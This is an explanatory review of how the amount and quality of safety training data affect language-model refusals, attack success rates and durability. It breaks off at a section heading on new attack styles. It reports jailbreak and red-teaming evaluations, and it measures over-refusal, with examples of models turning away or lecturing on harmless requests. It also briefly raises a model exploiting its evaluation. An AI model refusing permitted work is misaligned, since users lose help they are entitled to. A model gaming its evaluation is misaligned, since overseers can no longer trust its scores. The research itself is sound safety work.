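# How Much Safety Data a Language Model Needs, and Whether More of It Makes Safety Last

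## What safety data is and how its effects are measured

Safety data are the training examples that developers use to make a language model behave safely. Each example typically pairs a harmful request with a refusal. A language model is a program that predicts text, and one trained only on web text does not reliably refuse requests for, say, a phishing email. Developers then train it to refuse, using from a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples. Researchers disagree about how many examples this takes, and about whether using more makes the model more likely to keep refusing after further training. This matters in practice because many developers let customers, or anyone, further train the models they release.

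### Where safety data enters training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models along with the models, so outsiders can inspect every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens from which the model learns to predict the next token. The model then trains on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 or 100 billion more that prepare it for long documents. Researchers call the result a base model. It can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

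Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts went into a model's training, describes SFT as still using next-token prediction, on pairs of a prompt and a response. In a safety example, the prompt might be a request for help getting through a neighbour's locked door while she is away. The response would be a short refusal, perhaps suggesting a locksmith for anyone locked out of their own home. Training raises the probability of each token of that refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. The example contains no harmful answer, so SFT never directly lowers the probability of one.

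In preference training, each example has two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. If the prompt asks how to get through a locked door, the chosen response would be a refusal and the rejected one an answer that starts explaining how to get in. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) set out to simplify an older procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

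Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and q for the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as SFT left it. The loss that DPO minimises for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log(p_chosen / q_chosen) − log(p_rejected / q_rejected) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the reference copy holds the model back. Only the difference inside the brackets counts. Doubling the chosen probability and halving the rejected one gives log 4. So does halving the chosen one while the rejected one drops to an eighth. What DPO guarantees, then, is a shift of one response relative to the other, though Rafailov and colleagues show that each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, hardest where the model has the pair in the wrong order.

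Studies build pairs of chosen and rejected responses in different ways. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, the model itself answers each harmful prompt three times, and a pair results only if at least one answer is a refusal and another is unsafe. A model that already refuses everything would yield no pairs, so the size of the dataset depends partly on which model answers. Ettinger and colleagues made the pairs for their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, by having a large model write the chosen response and a far smaller one write the rejected response. A pair built this way on a safety prompt does not necessarily contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

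Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning on prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. None of the datasets in that stage is labeled as safety data.

### Counting how much

The most obvious way to measure the quantity of safety data is to count examples. In the SFT stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, three safety datasets supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts, or 4.0%. The DPO stage has less than a seventh as many safety prompts (11,881), but they make up a larger share of the mix, 5.9% of 200,000. Counted in tokens, the SFT share is probably below 4%, because many of the mathematics answers in the mix contain very long chains of reasoning. Some examples also share a prompt. The largest mathematics set in the mix repeats its prompts up to sixteen times with different answers.

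Training steps are another unit. At each step, the model's parameters change a little in response to one batch of examples, so the number of steps depends on the batch size and the number of passes through the data as well as the amount of data. Readers therefore can't tell from "500 steps of safety training" alone how much safety data a study used. For example, the recipe in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes 16,000 coding prompts and 16,200 instruction-following prompts for reinforcement learning, in batches of equal size. Training takes 240 steps on the coding prompts, which it goes through about twice, and 480 on the instruction-following prompts, which it goes through about four times.

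Safety datasets also differ in the variety of harms and attacks they cover. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses a set called SafeEdit, whose 4,050 training items cover 9 kinds of harm and 15 kinds of attack, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals. Each harmful query has a safe and an unsafe response, so the items can be used for SFT or preference training. Egida, the dataset in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), is smaller at 2,949 samples but has 27 topics. The higher count may not mean Egida is broader, because its labels are finer and one sample can have several.

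Two invented sets of 4,000 safety examples show how far these units can come apart. Assume batches of 100 examples in both cases.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Whole training mix | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the mix | 4% | 40% |
| Tokens per refusal | 20 | 200 |
| Refusal tokens in the set | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Training steps | 1,000 | 300 |
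| Distinct topics | 2 | 20 |

Training on Set B takes fewer steps, but the model trains on 12,000 refusals, compared with 4,000 for Set A. If B turned out safer, the number of examples could not be the reason, and there are at least four other possible reasons in the table.

Even counting safety examples can be difficult. The post-training recipe in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) has 378,301 preference pairs, but none of their sources is labeled as safety data, so a count based on labels would be zero. The researchers instead searched for pairs whose prompts also appear word for word among the SFT safety examples, and found 14,534.

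### Attack success, over-refusal and KL divergence

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, generally under a stated attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on which requests the testers draw, what they count as success and under what conditions they attack. The number of attempts can change the result greatly. If each request has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each independent try, a tester who tries once per request will report an ASR of about 10%, while one who tries ten times and keeps the most harmful answer will report about 65%.

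The ASR also depends on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same outputs. For Llama 3, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. Llama 3 looked safer than its predecessor, Llama 2, under the evaluator that gave the lowest figure and less safe under the one that gave the highest, though only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results vary partly because the evaluators count different things as a successful attack. A method that only searches for refusal phrases will count an obviously joking fake-news headline as a success. With another evaluator, which scored harm from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 cut the ASR from 4.6% to 1.3%.

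A difference in ASR of two or three points between separate studies is weak evidence, but a difference within one study, with the same requests and the same judge, is stronger evidence. For example, evaluations of Olmo 3 disagreed about whether DPO made the model safer. On the developers' own safety score, where higher is better, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model (which answers without written-out reasoning) from 89.5 to 89.9. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on other benchmarks and found that DPO raised the share of unsafe answers. The same study found a large and much clearer change over post-training as a whole. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.9% for the finished Instruct model and 7.6% for Think.

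A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so evaluations must also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of requests that a model should answer: "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Across the 32 models tested, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so the models that looked safest also tended to refuse the most harmless requests. Safety data can cause over-refusal directly. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the developers added short harmless requests to the mix because nearly all the short requests in the safety examples were otherwise paired with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse requests because they were short.

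The trade-off has since become much milder, at least on developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before a conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figures are 99.53% and 0.34%. Both rates still rise together, but only slightly. The harmless prompts in this test are probably easier than the hard subset of OR-Bench, which consists of safe prompts that several leading models had already refused.

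ASR and over-refusal describe what a model does. KL divergence describes how far its probabilities have moved. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P's probability times the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Suppose that only two tokens could open a reply to a harmful request, "Sorry" and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the first from the second is

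0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15

in units called nats. Two identical distributions would give 0. Swapping the models gives 1.36, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Researchers can compute it separately at each position in a reply and see where safety training changed the model. It also works as a brake: in the older form of preference training, a penalty proportional to the KL divergence keeps the model close to its reference copy, and β in the DPO formula is the size of that penalty.

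### The size of a fall and the level reached

Later training can make a model less safe, whether the fine-tuning is harmful (on data that teach compliance with harmful requests) or benign (on ordinary data). Studies of this effect may report how safe the model was at release, how far its safety fell, or how safe it was afterwards, and discussions of durability often conflate these measures.

A model that loses more of its safety during fine-tuning can still be the safer model afterwards. In a hypothetical example, one model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests at release and 70 after a customer fine-tunes it on ordinary office documents. A second model refuses 60 at release and 50 after the same fine-tuning. The first is less durable by either measure, since it loses 25 points compared with 10 for the second, and keeps 74% of its refusals compared with 83%. But after fine-tuning, its attack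 success rate (ASR) is 30%, while the second model's is 50%.

The size of the drop still matters if more training will follow. If each further round lowered a model's score by as much as the first round did, the first model would still be ahead after two rounds, at 45 to the second model's 40, but behind after three, at 20 to 30. Anyone who claims that more safety data makes safety last therefore needs to specify how much later training they mean, and whether "last" refers to the size of the drop or to the score that remains.

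Olmo 3's post-training shows a milder version of the pattern. Between SFT and the finished model, the safety score of the Instruct version fell from 92.1 to 89.5 at 32 billion parameters and from 89.5 to 87.6 at 7 billion. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence.

### Few examples or many

Some people expect a small amount of safety data to be enough. Support for this view comes from experiments in which a few hundred examples sharply improved safety scores, and from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects how it answers. Others expect reliable safety to require far more data than developers now use.

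The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton gave arguments on both sides in a 2022 forum post, *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* He considered all the data that teach a model to act as people intend, especially human feedback, rather than just data about refusals. In favor of needing less data, he noted that larger models learn more from each example, especially after pretraining, and that a model might do most of the reasoning about what is good for people by itself. In the limit, a model capable enough to understand exactly what "be intent aligned" means would need very little further information to be told to do it.

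Hilton gave several reasons why more data might be needed. A reward carries little information per attempt, and reinforcement learning from scratch has needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master simple video games. Scaling laws for models trained from scratch also imply a limit to how far a bigger model can reduce the data required. Those laws do not carry over to pretrained models, but he expected some lower bound to remain. Letting a model do more of the work might go wrong, and telling it a lot about how people evaluate it could help it exploit the evaluation. As models take on harder and more specialised tasks, there may also be more to specify.

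Hilton leaned, without much confidence, towards the view that not much data is needed. He wanted an answer because small and large datasets call for different work. Developers can scrutinize every example in a small dataset, and perhaps even consult the public on it, but a large one requires them to delegate to many people, check their work and guard against deliberate sabotage. Since a developer might collect some of each in practice, he recast the question as one about the whole trade-off between quality and quantity.

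A commenter on the post objected that data do not determine how a model generalises, which matters for any count of examples. Many different models can fit the same training set equally well, and some of them will behave badly elsewhere. Two models trained on the same refusals, with the same ASR at release, could therefore respond quite differently to later fine-tuning. Hilton replied that he had meant only to describe what the data reward, not to play down robustness. His considerations mostly concern how much data it takes to instil a behaviour, rather than how well the behaviour survives. But his suggestion that data quality might matter greatly only in the last few rounds of fine-tuning is relevant to survival, because the developer no longer controls which rounds are last once others can train the model.

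## How safety scores change as examples are added

The most direct way to find out how much safety data a model needs is to train copies of it on different amounts and give them all the same test. In most such experiments, the first few hundred or few thousand examples bring most of the improvement. Scores almost stop changing at about 1,000 examples in one recent experiment, but are still improving at 63,000 in another.

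### Early experiments

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. To make the safety examples, they took hostile questions from a public Anthropic dataset, reworded them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals. They trained three base models on the mixes: LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion. With no safety data, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Its harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The paper's headline claim that 3% safety data makes a large difference refers to mixes of about this size.

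Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested plain harmful requests but no deliberate attacks, and that they did not know whether a larger model would need the same number of examples. The wording of the examples also mattered. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

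Meta ran a much larger experiment for *Llama 2* (2023). It trained models on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. Meta then scored the models' answers with its own reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose, the worst answers gradually disappeared, and average helpfulness stayed flat.

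Scores on single requests can change more abruptly than the averages. When a user asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, the safety score was 0.05 with 1% of the safety data, 0.18 with 10% and 0.91 with 25%. Between 10,000 and 25,000 examples, the model went from telling insulting jokes with a disclaimer to opening with a refusal. That is far more than the 500 to 1,000 examples in the LLaMA experiment, but Meta's mix also contained much more other data. The 10,000 and 25,000 examples made up 1.1% and 2.7% of the whole mix, so the change came at a share not far from 3%. One prompt can't establish that the share matters more than the count, but it is a reason to be careful about applying a count from one training mix to another.

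*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) added safety data in rounds. In each round, one model wrote new attacks on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which then trained on its own best answers to them. The share of unsafe answers on 752 test prompts fell from 31.4% to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and finally 4.8%. The last round cut the number of unsafe answers by only eight. Human annotators found a smaller overall drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Each round's attacks targeted the model's current weaknesses, so the drops reflect the kind of data added as well as the amount.

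In a separate test that came closer to isolating the effect of quantity, Ge and colleagues varied the minimum scores an answer needed to enter the training set. Lowering the minimums added more data but also let in worse answers, so more data did not reliably produce a better model. The results stayed fairly stable across the whole range of minimums.

### A curve that flattens at 1,000 examples

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the finest-grained recent measurement in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model that they had taught to follow instructions but not to refuse. They then trained it by SFT on 600 to 1,800 examples from the safety dataset TRIDENT-Edge, and tested each version on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that look harmful. The table adds the number of unsafe answers, the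 gain from each additional 200 examples, and the number of training steps, all calculated from their figures. The step counts assume the batch size of 8 and two passes through the data that they chose for this experiment.

| Safety examples | Training steps | Unsafe answers (of 2,000) | Unsafe rate | Gain from the last 200 examples | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 55 | 2.75% | – | 11.4% |
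| 800 | 200 | 37 | 1.85% | 0.90 points | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 20 | 1.00% | 0.85 points | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 300 | 17 | 0.85% | 0.15 points | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 350 | 16 | 0.80% | 0.05 points | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 14 | 0.70% | 0.10 points | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 450 | 14 | 0.70% | 0 | 12.2% |

Unsafe answers fell by 35 between 600 and 1,000 examples, well beyond what chance would produce. The further drop after 1,000 examples was only six answers out of 2,000 and may be due to chance. With 20 unsafe answers observed at 1,000 examples, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%, and every later value in the table falls inside that range.

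This may be slightly too pessimistic, because all the models faced the same prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the model trained on 1,800 examples failed on 14 of the 20 prompts that the 1,000-example model had failed, and on no others. A standard test for paired results would give a p-value of about 0.03. If one of those 14 failures were on a new prompt instead, the p-value would rise to 0.07. The unsafe rate never rises from one row to the next, which may reflect a small real gain, but the whole tail could be noise. Retraining each model with a different random seed would add more variation, which the table can't show because it has only one figure for each size.

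A second reason not to treat 1,000 as the number of examples a model needs is that the 2,000 test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples. The flat part of the curve therefore shows that the model had learned about as much as it could from TRIDENT-Edge about prompts of that kind. On a separate benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), a model trained on 2,400 random examples from the dataset still gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the prompts, compared with 7.3% for a model trained on all 19,000.

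### Curves that keep falling

Two groups have varied the amount of data in DPO, starting from finished models that already refuse many harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, by the group that built the Egida dataset, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, then tested them on topics and attack styles absent from the training data. The full training sets cut ASR by 10% to 30%. For three of the models, most of the gain came within the first 2,000 pairs, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen kept improving roughly in proportion to the data.

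Part of this early flattening comes from how the team built the sets. Each pair needed an unsafe answer from the model itself, so the four sets ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 pairs. The first 2,000 pairs were almost all of the smallest set. The choice of model made more difference than a few thousand extra pairs. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was already safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

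In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) covered a much wider range, from 100 to 63,094 pairs. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured its ASR under refusal suppression, an attack that discourages the model from using its usual refusals. The pairs came from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. In a second series, they used only a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs in which one response was clearly safe and the other clearly unsafe. Before this training, the model's ASR was 34.9%.

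| Preference pairs | Training steps (approximate) | ASR, unfiltered pairs | ASR, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 at most | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | 39 | 25.0% | – |
| 5,406 | 42 | – | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 156 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 313 | 12.2% | – |
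| 63,094 | 493 | 9.9% | – |

The unfiltered series has no plateau. From 5,000 pairs to 40,000, each doubling of the data cut ASR by roughly a fifth. The benefit of each extra pair still shrank quickly. Adding 200 pairs lowered ASR by about 0.2 points between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, but by about 0.02 points between 40,000 and 63,094. The difference between 2,000 and 5,000 pairs (26.3% and 25.0%) is too small to mean much on a test of about 300 requests, and above 200 pairs each figure comes from a single training run.

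These results are consistent with the flat curve at 1,000 examples because Guan's team used a harder test. Li and colleagues tested ordinary prompts from the dataset they trained on. Their model already gave unsafe answers to fewer than 3% of these prompts at the smallest size, so it had little room to improve. Guan's team tested an attack that succeeded a third of the time, so scores could keep improving after they had leveled off on the easier test.

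### More examples or more training

Larger safety sets usually bring more training steps, so the extra training could partly explain the apparent effect of extra examples. Both tables above have this problem. In the first, tripling the examples triples the steps. In the second, the training recipe used batches of 256 pairs and went through the data twice, so training on 100 pairs updated the model's parameters only once or twice. With so few updates, it is unsurprising that the ASR did not change, and the result doesn't show that 100 pairs contain too little information. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures scaling under a fixed recipe, not the effect of quantity at a fixed amount of computation.

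To separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps, researchers would need to hold the number of steps constant, for instance by training on 600 examples for six passes and on 1,800 for two. If the results matched, repeating the 600 examples would have worked as well as adding new ones. Li and colleagues tried one, two and three passes, along with different batch sizes and learning rates, but only with 1,200 examples. They then used the settings that worked best at that size for the whole sweep, which may slightly favour the results in the middle of their table.

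The *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* experiment is less affected. Its safety examples were a small part of a large mix, so going from 100 to 2,000 of them lengthened training by only about a tenth, too little to explain the fall in harmfulness. But the model still trained on twenty times as many refusals, and the experiment can't show whether repeating the same 100 refusals twenty times as often would have worked as well.

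Extra steps do not always help, either. Li and colleagues compared training on a random sample of 2,400 examples from each of three datasets with training on the full dataset, using the same settings. The table shows the average over their safety tests and the average over their five over-refusal tests, for the Llama model described above and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 base model. Each cell gives the result for the sample, then for the full set.

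| Dataset | Full size | Llama, unsafe | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, unsafe | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.3% → 2.0% | 52.0% → 49.2% | 5.1% → 2.8% | 35.4% → 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 3.1% → 2.5% | 47.8% → 50.7% | 4.2% → 3.9% | 35.3% → 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 17.7% → 10.8% | 36.8% → 28.5% | 10.2% → 10.1% | 33.2% → 28.5% |

Expanding the training data to the complete WildJailbreak set, with over a hundred times as many examples and steps, barely changed Qwen's unsafe rate but cut Llama's by two-fifths. So even with the same data and settings, how much a larger set helps depends on the model.

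### Better examples

The table also shows how much the choice of dataset matters. Both models were safer after training on 2,400 random examples from either TRIDENT set than on all 262,000 from WildJailbreak. Safety scores alone are not a fair comparison of the datasets, because WildJailbreak also includes many harmless requests with helpful answers, and the models trained on the full set refused far fewer harmless prompts.

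The DPO experiment provides the strongest evidence on data quality. At 2,000 pairs, ASR was 12.8% with filtered data and 26.3% with unfiltered data. It took 40,000 unfiltered pairs to match 2,000 filtered ones. The number of training steps can't explain this difference, since 5,000 unfiltered pairs and 5,406 filtered pairs took almost the same number of steps (39 and 42) but gave ASRs of 25.0% and 0.3%.

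Training on all 63,094 pairs left the model considerably less safe than training on only the 5,406 filtered pairs. The full set includes the filtered pairs, and the model trained on it for more than ten times as long, yet its ASR was still 9.9%. A plausible explanation is that the roughly 57,700 additional pairs are less clear. If both responses in a pair are safe, or both are unsafe, DPO teaches the model to prefer one style of answer to another. When both are unsafe, it may even raise the probability of a harmful answer because that answer is the less harmful of the two. Guan and colleagues found the same ordering on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the full set brought ASR down to 12.5% and the filtered subset brought it to zero.

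Those near-zero figures describe the model straight after safety training, and ASR rose again when the team put it through benign fine-tuning.

Careful selection also helps in SFT. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core in five ways. Their preferred method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to pick short prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible. The model gave unsafe answers to 19.7% of the jailbreak prompts in the SALAD-Bench benchmark after training on a random 1,200 examples, and to 10.0% after training on the 1,200 chosen this way. The gap was much smaller on plain harmful requests (3.5% with random examples and 2.2% with selected ones), where there was less room for improvement.

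### What more safety data costs

The main drawback of adding safety data is over-refusal, which rises steeply in several experiments. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the LLaMA model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The first 500 to 1,000 examples had already made the model much safer, and adding more mostly made it more annoying to use. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests with alarming words for the model to learn to tell them apart from harmful ones.

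*Llama 2* reports the same tendency at a larger scale. With all 100,000 safety examples, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but the rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts written to look dangerous. In one of Meta's examples, the user asks how "sex in a pan", a food, tastes. With little safety data, the model invented descriptions of an Asian dish. With half the safety data or more, it lectured the user about sexual conduct.

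In the Egida experiments, the effect of more safety data on refusals of harmless prompts varied between models. These refusals stayed fairly stable in three of the four models at the original dataset sizes. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was also the safest, they rose after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000. The team then built larger sets of 10,000 to 100,000 pairs for two of the models. At 50,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of the prompts in a broad set of harmless requests and 70% of those in a harder set. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen did not refuse more often even at 100,000 pairs.

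Over-refusal also held steady, at 11% to 13%, in the sweep from 600 to 1,800 examples. With 500 test prompts, differences of a point or two are not meaningful. However, the sweep has no measurement below 600 examples, so most of the increase in over-refusal may have happened before that point. The test was probably lenient too. In the comparison of full and partial datasets, which used a higher learning rate, Llama trained on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge examples refused 56% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the benchmark from which Bianchi's 50 prompts came. The 2023 and 2026 results on that benchmark look similar.

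DPO on the 5,406 filtered pairs had mixed effects on over-refusal. It raised over-refusal from 47.6% to 69.2% in the smallest model that Guan and colleagues tested, and from 3.2% to 5.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, while the attack success rate dropped to zero under both attacks they used. A large gain in safety therefore doesn't have to come with more over-refusal.

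The most effective way to reduce over-refusal in these studies was to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Li and colleagues kept 1,200 safety examples and added 1,200 of these. Over-refusal on their validation prompts fell from 12.0% to 1.4%, while the unsafe rate rose from 0.85% to 1.10%, a difference of five answers in 2,000. The improvement was smaller on independent benchmarks. Llama trained on the combined 2,400 examples refused 28% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 56% for a model trained on 2,400 safety examples alone, but its average unsafe rate was 4.4% instead of 2.1%. The validation prompts came from the same automated process as the added examples, which probably explains the larger improvement there.

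The Egida team, by contrast, advised against mixing safe requests with unsafe ones during safety training. The disagreement may come from the training method or from the kind of harmless request used. Unlike a request for a cake recipe, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one teaches the model where the boundary between the two lies.

Losses in general ability are smaller and less consistent. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found none on the BoolQ reading test, where accuracy was 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples and 77.2% without any. Ge and colleagues saw helpfulness scores fall by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last. When Li's team trained a finished Llama 3.1 model on their 2,400 examples, its score fell from 68.4% to 66.9% on the MMLU knowledge test and from 85.7% to 83.8% on a test of school mathematics. Training on the much larger TRIDENT-Edge set lowered the scores to 66.3%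 and 83.8%, so most of the loss appeared with the smaller set.

Very large amounts of safety data can do more damage. With 100,000 pairs, the big Qwen model in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* lost around 10% of its score on a set of general benchmarks. The small Llama scored about the same on those but did much worse on open-ended questions. Those answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so a model loses points even if only its style changes. But the small Llama was also refusing many harmless requests by then, and those refusals are not useful answers.

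### How much developers use

Developers of complete models have used far more safety data than the point where these curves begin to flatten. Meta had about 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2 in 2023, and the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think alone had almost 90,000 safety prompts. According to the Egida team, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Tulu 3 use preference datasets that often contain millions of examples, but those totals cover every kind of behaviour, not only safety.

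At the other extreme, *STAR-1* (2025) provides a safety dataset of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, the examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies, and the dataset's creators kept those that GPT-4o scored highest. Olmo 3 Think's SFT stage has about ninety times as many safety prompts. STAR-1 could not directly replace them, because it supplements models that can already reason, while Olmo's safety prompts are part of a mix of over two million. If the share of safety data matters as well as the count, a developer with a mix that large would need tens of thousands of safety examples to reach even 3%.

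Meta's experience suggests that the type of data can matter more than the amount at some stages. Its annotators wrote only a few thousand example answers to harmful prompts. The model quickly learned to write safe responses, often more detailed than the annotators', so Meta stopped collecting examples and had people compare the model's answers instead.

Rare failures are another reason to collect more examples. *Llama 2* describes safety as a long-tail problem, where the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. Tests of the usual size can't measure progress on such cases. If extra data cut a model's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a test with 2,000 prompts would probably show about two unsafe answers before and none after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even a perfect score on 2,000 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of about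 one in 700. A developer whose model answers millions of requests a day could therefore have good reason to keep adding examples long after the published curves flatten, provided the new examples cover cases that the old ones don't.

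## Whether larger safety sets cover attacks and behaviours they do not contain

Suppose a safety set contains 1,000 plainly worded requests for help with burglary, each paired with a refusal. A developer could double its size with more of the same, with requests on a new topic such as fraud, or with a new attack style, such as burglary requests wrapped in a short story. A test drawn from the same source as the training data, like the one on which scores leveled off at about 1,000 examples, can't show how the model would handle topics or attack styles missing from that data. To find out, researchers have to keep some topics or attacks out of training and test the model on those.

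### New topics

Refusals carry over fairly well from one topic to another. Guan and colleagues used DPO to train separate copies of their models, each on preference pairs about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity (which includes insults, manipulation and discrimination), or on a general mix. They tested each copy on all four kinds of request under the refusal-suppression attack. The training prompts for the three topics hardly overlapped. Each figure for a trained model is the average of three training runs.

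| Model | Test requests | ASR before | After general mix | After cybercrime | After physical harm | After toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | General | 37.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| | Cybercrime | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| | Physical harm | 40.0% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| | Toxicity | 13.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | General | 38.7% | 32.3% | 41.3% | 30.3% | 32.0% |
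| | Cybercrime | 37.3% | 25.9% | 38.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| | Physical harm | 36.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% | 25.3% | 27.6% |
| | Toxicity | 16.0% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

Of all the training sets, the cybercrime pairs lowered the cybercrime ASR the least. In Llama they cut it to 42.3%, while pairs about physical harm cut it to 24.9%, and in Qwen they had almost no effect. The likely reason is that there were only 787 cybercrime pairs, compared with 1,500 in every other set, so the model also trained for about half as many steps. If so, the number of pairs mattered more here than whether they covered the right topic.

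The topic of the safety data seems to matter somewhat when the amount is equal. Llama's attack success rate on cybercrime requests was 11 percentage points higher after training on safety data about toxicity than after training on safety data about physical harm. But that is a difference of only about seven of the test's 67 cybercrime requests, and Qwen showed no such difference.

The Egida experiments had similar results. They excluded three broad topics from training (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health), along with nine of the 20 attack styles. As training data increased, the 8-billion-parameter Llama became safer on all the held-out topics. Its ASR varied little between those topics but much more between attack styles.

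### New attack styles

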